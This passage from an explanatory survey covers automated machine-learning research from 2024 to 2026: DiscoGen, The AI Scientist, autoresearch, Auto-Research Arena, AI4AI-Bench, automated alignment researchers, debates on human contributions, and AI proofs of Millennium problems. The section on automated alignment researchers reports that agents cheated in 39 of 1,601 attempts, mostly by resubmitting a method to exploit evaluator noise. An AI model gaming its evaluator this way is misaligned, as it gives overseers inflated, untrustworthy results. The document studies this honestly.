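VAD-CFR and ASI-Arch did much better on the tests that had guided the search than on other tests. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a system for measuring this gap. In each DiscoGen task, a language model writes part of a learning algorithm, such as a loss function or an optimiser, and can experiment on some datasets as it works. DiscoGen then runs the finished algorithm on other datasets, which the model was never told about.

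DiscoGen makes its tasks by combining options. In language modelling, for example, a task leaves open at least one of three parts of the algorithm, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 choices. Each of four datasets can be visible, hidden or unused, and 50 of the 81 arrangements have at least one visible and one hidden dataset. With two codebases, three goals and two starting points, this makes 7 × 50 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 4,200 tasks. The total over 14 fields is about 99 billion, but the tasks are less varied than this suggests, since 98% of them are in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

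Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight models on a fixed selection of these tasks. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 71% of attempts when it had to write one part of an algorithm, but in only 41% when it had to write every part. On the visible datasets, the standard human-designed algorithms had an Elo rating of 1,129 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 1,031. On the hidden datasets, the gap grew from 98 points to 146, enough for the standard algorithms to win about 70% of comparisons. This suggests some overfitting to the visible data, although the uncertainty in the ratings is almost as large as the increase. Some programs failed outright on the hidden datasets because the model had written the size of the visible data into the code.

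These models date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the ratings are probably out of date. The findings on prompts may stay relevant for longer. Goldie and colleagues had a second language model rewrite DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions 30 times, based on DeepSeek-V3.2's results on either the same task each time or a new one. Prompts developed on 30 tasks scored 1,067 on hidden datasets, compared with 965 for prompts developed on one. In fields not used to develop the prompts, the scores were 1,024 and 983 respectively. A variety of tasks helped here, as it had for LPG and DiscoRL. Scores on the visible datasets showed no such trend, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the improvement.

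### Evolution against repeated sampling

Comparing the evolutionary loop with a much simpler method can show how much the evolutionary part contributes. The simpler method is to ask the language model for a program many times, without showing it any earlier attempts, and keep the best one.

Evolutionary search should do better than repeated sampling when a solution needs several steps. Suppose a better program requires three changes and the model proposes each one in 1 of every 20 attempts. A single attempt has a 1 in 8,000 chance of including all three. A search that keeps each improvement as it appears needs about 20 attempts per change, or 60 in total. This works only if each change raises the score by itself. If the model can already write the complete solution once in 50 attempts, repeated sampling is just as good.

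A comparison in the ASI-Arch paper shows how much the system around the language model matters. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program in the style of AlphaEvolve, the same language model and 120 attempts each. ASI-Arch produced valid designs in 37% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8%. ASI-Arch's best design was also better, but it came from about 45 valid designs rather than about 10, which would favour ASI-Arch even if the two systems' designs were equally good on average. Both systems evolve a population, so ASI-Arch's advantage must come from other features, such as the notes on the literature, the checks and the automatic debugging, which the team built for this task.

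In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal compared simple sampling methods with elaborate evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, machine-learning competitions and the design of scaffolds, the programs that control how an agent uses a language model. The simple methods matched or beat the elaborate ones in all three areas. For the mathematical problems, the results depended mainly on how experts had defined the search space and what knowledge they had put in the prompt. For scaffolds, the scores were so noisy and the test sets so small that the search often selected a design that had scored well by chance, and a hand-designed scaffold that takes a majority vote did best. The study did not cover multi-agent learning rules or GRPO, so nobody yet knows whether a search without an evolving population would have found VAD-CFR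 or POISE's best variant just as quickly.

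## AI agents that carry out machine-learning research, 2024 to 2026

In AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch, a fixed program ran the outer loop. A research agent is a language model that uses tools to run more of this loop. It chooses the next experiment, writes the code, reads the output and decides whether to continue, investigate or give up. In the toy problem with three update rules, an agent could try the new rule for a fourth step, see that it divides zero by zero and fix the rule. Since 2024, researchers have tested agents on tasks ranging from tuning a small model to writing a complete paper.

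### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners released the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024. It proposed ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers, but started from code templates that people prepared for each topic. The second version, which Yamada and colleagues described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), no longer needed the templates.

The second version runs experiments in four stages. The agent gets a basic implementation of its idea working, tunes the settings, carries out the main research plan, and then runs ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Within each stage, it uses a tree search in which each node is a piece of code with its results, and it extends the promising nodes. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that a larger tree gave better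 results.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, under the usual blind review. One received scores of 6 ("weak accept"), 7 ("accept") and 6. These scores put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Lu and colleagues call it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass a standard peer review.

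The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so three average papers would have received about two acceptances on average, with a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one. The system can therefore produce a paper that could be accepted as ordinary workshop work, but its acceptance rate of one in three is slightly worse than the workshop's average.

Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the first version independently in 2025. Coding errors stopped 42% of its experiments, and it presented some established techniques as new. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to using peer review as a test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate papers cheaply,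 submit many and announce only the successes, although the Sakana team disclosed its two failures.

### Five minutes at a time

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, set agents a much narrower task in *autoresearch* (2026). The agent receives one file of code that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. It edits the file, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score and tries again. The score is bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each byte of new text with the model's predictions, so a lower score is better. Karpathy's agent reduced the score from about 0.991 to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 runs.

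Many such edits only change hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Programs that tune hyperparameters have existed for decades, and *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with agents on Karpathy's task. One, TPE, sorts past runs into better and worse, then picks settings that are common among the better runs and rare among the worse. Another, CMA-ES, draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that did well.

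Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the team ran it three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings. Software had extracted these settings from Karpathy's file, and people had chosen their ranges. The table gives the average best score, the standard deviation over the three searches, and the share of runs that ran out of memory.

| Method | Could change | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
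|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent, with Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent, with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

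The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. Its steps were about a seventh as long as TPE's, and it hardly improved on Karpathy's starting point. Agents that edited the code did much better. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even these fall short of the best classical method, but TPE and the agent using Opus 4.6 are tied, since the gap between them is 0.0002, a tenth of the variation between searches. TPE still takes far less computation, because the 24 hours don't include the time the language model spends writing.

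Centaur, the team's own method, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but in 30% of trials the language model is given the proposal and the current distribution and can replace the proposal, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result either way. With Opus 4.6, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, more than the variation of either method. With smaller language models, its lead was too small to be meaningful.

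### Nine targets instead of one

A single score rewards only one kind of improvement. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) kept Karpathy's small language model but set nine separate targets, each a quantity to reduce. A program counts only if it scores below 1.05 bits per byte, a threshold slightly above the starting program's score, and stays within limits on other resources. For example, when the target is model size, the program may not use more memory or more computation per token than the original.

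Each search gets 100 experiments, counting the run of the starting program and any that crash. Each candidate trains for up to ten minutes. Chen and colleagues ran each of six scaffolds with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the best result from any scaffold.

| Target | Starting program | Best with Opus 5 | Best with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
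| Training tokens to reach 1.05 (millions) | 399 | 152 | 160 |
| Parameter updates to reach 1.05 | 761 | 267 | 302 |
| Training time to reach 1.05 (seconds) | 600 | 210 | 240 |
| Training FLOP per token (millions) | 239 | 52 | 67 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Memory per user while generating (KiB) | 33,790 | 1.0 | 51.5 |
| Time to generate 512 tokens (ms) | 465 | 50 | 63 |
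| The same after a long prompt (ms) | 642 | 29 | 47 |

Some of these reductions are enormous because the limits were loose enough to allow them, so the choice of limit strongly affects what the agent finds. One kibibyte is less than a byte for each of the 2,048 tokens in the memory test, so that program almost certainly did not store most of the text. It could still pass, presumably because a few nearby words are enough to score below 1.05. When Chen and colleagues relaxed the limit to 2.0, one scaffold's smallest model shrank from 18.9 million parameters to 0.7 million, with a score of 1.996.

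The simplest scaffold, Sequential Search, keeps one program, tries one change at a time and keeps the change if it helps. It ranked second overall with both models. AutoScientists, a team of cooperating agents, ranked first with Opus 5 but fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra, while GEAR, which evolves a population, rose from fourth to first. These shifts are probably due partly to how soon the agents stopped. With GPT-6 Astra, AutoScientists used only 30 of its 100 experiments on average, and Arbor, which keeps a tree of hypotheses, used 15. The rankings are also based on one result per target, so luck may account for some of the differences.

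Sequential Search's success fits the finding of Gideoni, Risi and Gal that simple methods match elaborate evolutionary ones. But it differs from blind sampling because the agent sees earlier experiments, including the failures.

Chen and colleagues included TPE in the Opus 5 comparison, where it came last by a wide margin. It only halved the memory per user, because it could adjust preset hyperparameters but could not rewrite how the model stores what it has read. It could therefore tie with the best code-editing agent on Karpathy's task only because good settings were largely enough to reach that task's target.

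### Ideas that people had already published

Chen and colleagues catalogued 32 findings from the searches, 20 of which the agents had adopted as improvements. One came from a search for the smallest model under the looser limit of 2.0. The starting Transformer has eight blocks, each with its own parameters. The new one stores a single block and applies it eight times, with

u = h + αₗ × Attn(h)

h ← u + βₗ × MLP(u).

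Here h is the list of numbers representing a token, Attn brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes the result. The model learns a separate α and β for each pass l, so the same block can make a large change on one pass and a small one on the next. Other researchers had published work on such "looped" Transformers in 2026, including a way to scale the changes by the number of passes.

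The agent also found a way to reduce the memory that Adam needs for its averages of squared gradients. It keeps one average for the whole list of numbers that represents a token, so a list of 512 numbers needs one stored value instead of 512. Adam-mini, a published method, uses the same principle.

A third finding applies simple algebra to a step in the model that computes s = r², where r is never negative. Backpropagation later needs the slope, 2r, so the program normally keeps r in memory. The agent's program instead keeps s and calculates the slope as 2√s.

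The agents' methods often differed in detail from the published methods they resembled, but language models are trained on human research, so the resemblance is weak evidence of independent discovery. The final programs also combine many changes, so it is hard to tell how much any one idea contributed.

To test whether the ideas were useful elsewhere, Chen and colleagues gave the whole collection to a new search for the best possible score, with up to an hour of training per candidate. None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the starting program, but 203 of the 305 across all rounds did. The winner shared one table of token values across several layers, moved capacity between layers and split one part of each block into two. It reduced the training loss from 2.675 to 2.544 with the same amount of training data, and from 2.617 to 2.544 with the same computation. On new text,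 the score improved from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte with no increase in size.

These gains are solid for so small a model, but there was no matching search without the collection of ideas, so it's unclear whether the collection caused them. Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra might have found a similar design in 305 attempts without it. The gains from good ideas also didn't simply add together. Applying an existing part of the block twice, without new parameters, gave 0.9349, which was worse than the starting score.

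### Why short tests mislead

Chen and colleagues also took six winning programs from the ten-minute searches and trained them for an hour without further changes. At first they did well. One of GEAR's programs scored 0.9593 after 30 minutes and 1.0 billion tokens, a level the starting program needed about 48 minutes and 1.8 billion tokens to reach. Its lead lasted until about minute 51. By minute 60 all six programs scored worse than the starting program, with scores between 0.9365 and 0.9765 against its 0.9295.

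The main reason is the learning rate. Each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small sample of text, so large steps keep the parameters jumping around a good solution. Reducing the learning rate lets them settle, which lowers the loss quickly, but very small steps stop the model from learning much more. A program that reduces its learning rate early therefore does well in a short test and then stalls. The agents had tuned the programs to do well in a ten-minute test. In GEAR's program the rate reached its minimum, 2% of the starting value, after about 27 minutes, and in one from AutoScientists it reached zero after about 24.

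Short tests can also favour small models over large ones that would do better in a longer run. A small network processes more text in ten minutes, but it has less capacity to benefit from further training. Similar reversals had appeared in Li and Talwalkar's tests and in the search that found Lion.

Longer tests would help, but an agent could then test fewer ideas. With 20 GPU-hours, it can train 60 candidates for 20 minutes each or 12 candidates for 100 minutes each. Human researchers face the same choice, though experienced ones may know which early gains tend to disappear. The combined program was tested at one hour, so nobody knows whether it would still be ahead at ten hours.

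### Settings or learning rules

Agents can improve a score without changing how a model learns, and most benchmarks don't distinguish these gains from improvements to learning. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm, and the task of improving that algorithm. The agent has four hours on one GPU and can check a quick, approximate score any number of times. It submits only its code, which the evaluator uses to retrain the model from scratch for up to 12 hours. The evaluator then measures the result with a test that the agent could not run.

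To combine the ten tasks, the team gives the original algorithm a score of 0.1 and a perfect result a score of 1. An improvement scores

0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the remaining gap closed).

In one task the agent removes parameters from a language model while trying to keep its predictions good. One submission lowered perplexity from the original method's 53.4 to 16.2. Perplexity is an exponential, so the team compares logarithms. The gap to a perfect perplexity of 1 fell from ln 53.4 = 3.98 to ln 16.2 = 2.79, a 30% reduction that earned a score of 0.37.

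The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250 across its settings, and GPT-5.6 Sol was second with 0.191. In 124 attempts, the agent produced something worse than the original or no working model. This count is more informative than the average scores because a "perfect" result is often impossible. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require predicting every word of new text with certainty.

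A language model then sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the run was organised, such as its length, its hyperparameters or which version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed the loss, the update rule, the training data or the source of the correct answers. These 122 had an average score of 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the other 141. Stronger agents were more likely to make such changes, so the agents' ability may explain part of the difference. Letting the agent's model reason for longer raised the share of submissions with such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

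One task accounts for much of that advantage. The original code trained a language model by reinforcement learning to solve puzzles on a board. The best submissions generated many boards, calculated the optimal moves and trained the model to copy them, which gave a perfect score. Without this task, the averages are 0.182 and 0.128. Copying a solver was sensible, and a search over update rules could not have found this approach. But it isn't a better form of reinforcement learning, and it worked because a program could calculate the puzzle's solution.

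Chi and colleagues also describe a rare case in which an agent built its own research tool. The agent had to choose how to average 72 trained models, and each test took about 190 seconds. It kept the models and test images in the GPU's memory, which cut each test to 0.38 seconds, and then compared five methods properly. A fixed search loop would have used the slow test every time.

### Automated alignment researchers

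Agents have done better where people supplied good measurements and the agents had more time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports work at Anthropic on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and deception (stating something the model treats as false).

For each failure, other agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each round, an agent described a training method in a short paper, had its code checked by a monitor, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test questions.

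The score was the geometric mean of the gains on three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 64% of the gap to a perfect result on one benchmark and 25% on another, the geometric mean is √(0.64 × 0.25) = 40%. If it closes 80% on the first and nothing on the second, the mean is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving on only one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

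The leading methods also improved results on another benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted when the team applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. Because the agents had no access to that benchmark, this is stronger evidence than most of the searches described so far produced.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, since each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not run and revise it. Taking the best of about 150 scored methods also inflates the agents' result. The team acknowledges both problems and takes the result to show that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

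The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 where they chose their own direction. But all the agents could read the human literature, and they relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, building on a 2023 study. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly the DPO loss. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

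The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, according to a monitor that examined the attempts afterwards. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score through random variation. Earlier searches had a similar selection problem, but here the agents exploited the evaluator's noise deliberately.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to select data, and the full training has many other aims, so the two models are less close than their scores make them appear.

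All this work depends on benchmarks that people had already built. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research can't be checked this way, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept this limit and restrict their claims to failures that a benchmark or audit can measure.

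### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions of this harder kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the structure of the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, reviewed the results.

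Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the language model and separate funds for GPUs. The agents searched the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, nearly all without help. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, dropped them when the results were weak and settled for less interesting claims. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no good method existed, which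 its few experiments could not show.

Criticism from AI reviewers didn't help the agents much. The reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, and its comments included many of the objections the authors later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications instead of redesigning the experiments, and each finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also failed to answer the question, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

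Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team had to use Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger models have appeared since. But both models failed in much the same ways, and none of the failures came from a lack of programming skill. The agent made poor decisions about what would count as good evidence, which it had to judge without the numerical measure of progress that people had supplied in the other experiments.

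### What the laboratories report

AI companies also publish evidence from their own work, where agents can use larger models and more computation. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, with success judged by a language model. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks.

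Neither measures independent research. A programming session can be open-ended without containing a research question, and the judge may share the weaknesses of the model it assesses. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for instance, the AI reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. The number of weeks saved is closer to what matters, but it depends on the researchers' guess at how long they would have taken alone. Kirgis and colleagues add that the 81-page document OpenAI published about its new models does not mention Sol's part in training Luna.

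Outsiders can't easily run the missing tests. Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not use the company's strongest model. They were still seeking access when they published.

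## The dispute over what people still supply, 2019 to 2026

In every search described so far, people chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. Researchers disagree about whether this is temporary or reflects something machines can't do. Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) makes the fullest case that it is temporary. The title is short for AI-generating algorithms, programs that would learn for themselves how to produce general AI.

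Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs, contrasted this idea with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and someone must later combine them. He listed 58 candidate blocks, including convolution and curiosity, and called the list very partial. Combining them would be hard because one block can help or interfere with another, and 58 blocks already form 1,653 pairs.

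Clune's first reason for expecting automation to win was the history of machine learning. Researchers usually begin by programming a whole system by hand. When that fails, they hand-code some parts and let the machine learn how to use them, and with enough data and computation they eventually let it learn everything. Computer vision went through all three stages. Clune expected architectures, learning algorithms and training environments to follow the same path, and he cited Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* in support. Automated searches also held the best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the time.

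That lead in architectures did not last. People designed the Transformer, which replaced the best architectures from those searches, and the optimisers reported for the large training runs of 2026. DiscoRL is better evidence for Clune, since its rule beat the published human-designed ones on Atari. He had expected manual design to stay ahead in the near to middle term, so the mixed record doesn't refute him, but a forecast that allows for so much delay is hard to test.

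Clune's second reason was that evolution has already produced general intelligence without a designer, which shows that such a process can work. It might still take more computation than researchers have, and Clune accepted that they would need to find a version that requires far less.

Clune considered the training environments the hardest part. Someone who automates the learning algorithm has to design environments for it instead, so he wanted a program to generate those too. But the generator needs a reward, and the obvious one, higher intelligence, would be useless at the start. Bacteria would all score zero on an IQ test, so evolution could not use the scores to select among them. A reward can also steer the search away from a useful discovery. The microwave oven came out of research on radar, and a programme that rewarded engineers for heating food slightly faster would probably have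 missed it. Clune left the choice of reward open, and he acknowledged that researchers might also have to supply the basic materials of the networks.

### Skill and what it cost

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can obtain almost any level of skill by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has encountered before.

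A developer can make a program add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 by writing in the rules of addition or by giving it a table of all one million answers. Both programs get every sum right, but neither can learn to multiply. A third program that learns addition from twenty examples, and then multiplication from twenty more, gets the same score on addition but is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

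A fair comparison therefore needs systems with similar priors and experience. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) accepts the definition but points out that inborn structure is hard to weigh against experience, for example if people are born with some structure for learning language. Chollet's solution was to fix the priors in advance. In his ARC puzzles, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which people also have.

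Chollet discounts a result by how much human help went into it. Lion is much more useful than what AutoML-Zero found, but by that standard AutoML-Zero may have achieved more than the search that found Lion, because it started from empty programs and Lion's search started from copies of AdamW.

### Roitblat's argument

Roitblat treats human help as a barrier. His 2025 argument has four steps:

1. People give current models well-structured problems, with a representation, a set of possible moves and a test for success. The model only adjusts its parameters. Roitblat calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt".
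2. A general intelligence must be able to structure problems for itself. This includes problems such as climate change, for which nobody has a complete list of moves or an agreed test for success.
3. Some problems, called insight problems, require a new representation, and there is no known method for producing one.
4. Good benchmark scores don't answer these objections, because a score does not reveal how a model found its answers.

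He concludes that neither current models nor foreseeable ones can become AGI, though future inventions might make it possible.

The first step is mostly true as history. To explain why it matters, Roitblat compares a model to a runner who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish and then walks across the line. The runner deserves no credit but might still be able to run a marathon, which only a race without the car would show. Similarly, a model that has always received its architecture from people may or may not be able to design one. People no longer need to supply everything on his list of human contributions. Programs have been choosing filter sizes and connections since 2016, and research agents now choose learning rates and the number of layers.

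People also inherit most of their representations. Evolution supplies some, and schools teach others, such as written numbers and algebra. Roitblat observes that anyone with high-school algebra can use E = mc², while formulating it took Einstein. By that standard, most people use representations that somebody else made, and Einstein himself built on earlier physics. Roitblat could reply that humanity as a whole developed its ideas without an outside engineer. That reply is good, but it gives up the claim that inheriting representations rules out general intelligence. The question then is whether AI systems can add to the representations they inherit.

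The fourth step is right that a score can't prove how a model works. A company could generate every likely ARC puzzle, pay people to label each one with its rule, and train a model to repeat the labels. But a score can still make one explanation much more probable than another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a general method for some kind of puzzle, and that otherwise it relies on memorised answers. If either kind of model would pass a published test 90% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If a model with the general method would pass a test of new puzzles 80% of the time, and one relying on memorised answers would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 64%.

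The same caution applies to Roitblat's own inference that a system trained to fill in missing words probably only imitates patterns in text. The training task doesn't settle which methods the system learned, just as selection for survival and reproduction didn't prevent people from doing algebra.

This leaves most of the weight on the third step, that machines have no way to solve insight problems.

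### Chessboards without colours

Roitblat's main example is the mutilated checkerboard, which becomes easy once someone colours the squares. Researchers often give this puzzle to SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. At a 2018 competition, the boards ranged from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20, and no solver finished the two largest within 5,000 seconds.

A year later, Heule, Kiesl and Biere, in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards*, presented a short proof that does not use colours. They had modified a solver so that it could reason "without loss of generality". It could exclude an arrangement of dominoes if every full covering that contained the arrangement could become another full covering without it. When they read the solver's proofs, they noticed some unusually short exclusions, which came from two patterns:

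- **Two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other.** They fill a 2 × 2 block, and two vertical dominoes would fill the same block.
- **A horizontal domino on top of two vertical ones.** The vertical pair can move up one square and the horizontal domino down two, and they still cover the same six squares.

The first swap reduces the number of horizontal dominoes, and the second keeps the number the same but moves one of them down, so the swaps can't go on forever. If a full covering existed, repeated swaps would turn it into one with neither pattern, so a solver needs to consider only coverings with neither pattern. This leaves so few possibilities that an ordinary solver quickly rules them all out. A proof for the 50 × 50 board took about a second to produce, and a formally verified checker confirmed it.

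The clue came from the modified solver, but people did much of the remaining work. The solver was not especially good at these boards, and its own proofs were far longer. Heule and colleagues recognised that the patterns were general and wrote a tool to exclude them everywhere on the board. They suggested that computers should search for their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones.

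A change of encoding can also make the colouring argument routine. Each possible domino gets a variable that is 1 if the domino is on the board and 0 if it isn't. Each square gives an equation, because the variables of the dominoes that could cover it must add up to 1. A standard method for finding contradictions in linear equations is to multiply each equation by some number and add them up so that the variables cancel. Each domino's variable appears in two equations, one for each square it covers, so neighbouring squares must have opposite multipliers, such as +1 and −1, and these are the two colours. On the ordinary board with two opposite corners missing, the sum is 0 = 32 − 30, which is false.

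A textbook method finds the colouring without anyone suggesting it, if someone has written the puzzle as equations. Whether a puzzle needs insight depends on the representation and the available steps, and here a person chose both.

Some solvers can also extend the representation themselves. In extended resolution, a proof may define new variables that stand for combinations of the old ones. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) applies this to the chessboard without reformulating the puzzle. In 2026, *Apply All, Prove Once* added reusable lemmas to proofs based on remainders. For boards of 380 × 380 and larger, the most compact of these proofs are shorter than the formula that states the problem. The solvers and proof generators create their new variables by following procedures that people wrote, so these new representations are modest.

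### Open problems in mathematics

Roitblat also made a prediction that is easier to test: models would fail on insight problems with no known answer. They can repeat the solutions to well-known insight problems because people have published them. In 2026, mathematics provided several tests with results that software could check. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), a Google DeepMind system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, two of which had been open for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in which a program checks every step.

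Much harder problems followed. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents proved it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

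OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a counterexample. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once succeeded 88 hours after the first agents had started. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

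Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the solution by far the most important proof yet found by an AI model, if it holds up. Mathematicians broadly accept the proof as correct because its Lean code compiles, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), but they have found the 166-page written version almost unreadable.

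In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thought ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s.

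On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he said he did not yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force.

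Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement correctly states the intended problem, and in late November 2026 the four results differed in how far this had been checked.

| Result | Check of the steps | Check of the statement and other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean code compiles | Mathematicians broadly accept the result |
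| Yang–Mills, first half | About a million lines of Lean | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI confirmed the statement; the 1,147-page written proof was unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent Lean checks | No outsider had reported checking the statement |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | No outside check reported | No outsider had reported checking the statement; a numerical certificate that the proof needs was unreleased |

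These results count heavily against Roitblat's prediction. He could answer that the problems were already well-structured, since people had stated them precisely and Lean provided the legal moves and the test for success. But Lean's legal moves include defining new mathematical objects, so a program can create a representation while working inside one that people gave it, and a well-structured problem can still require insight.

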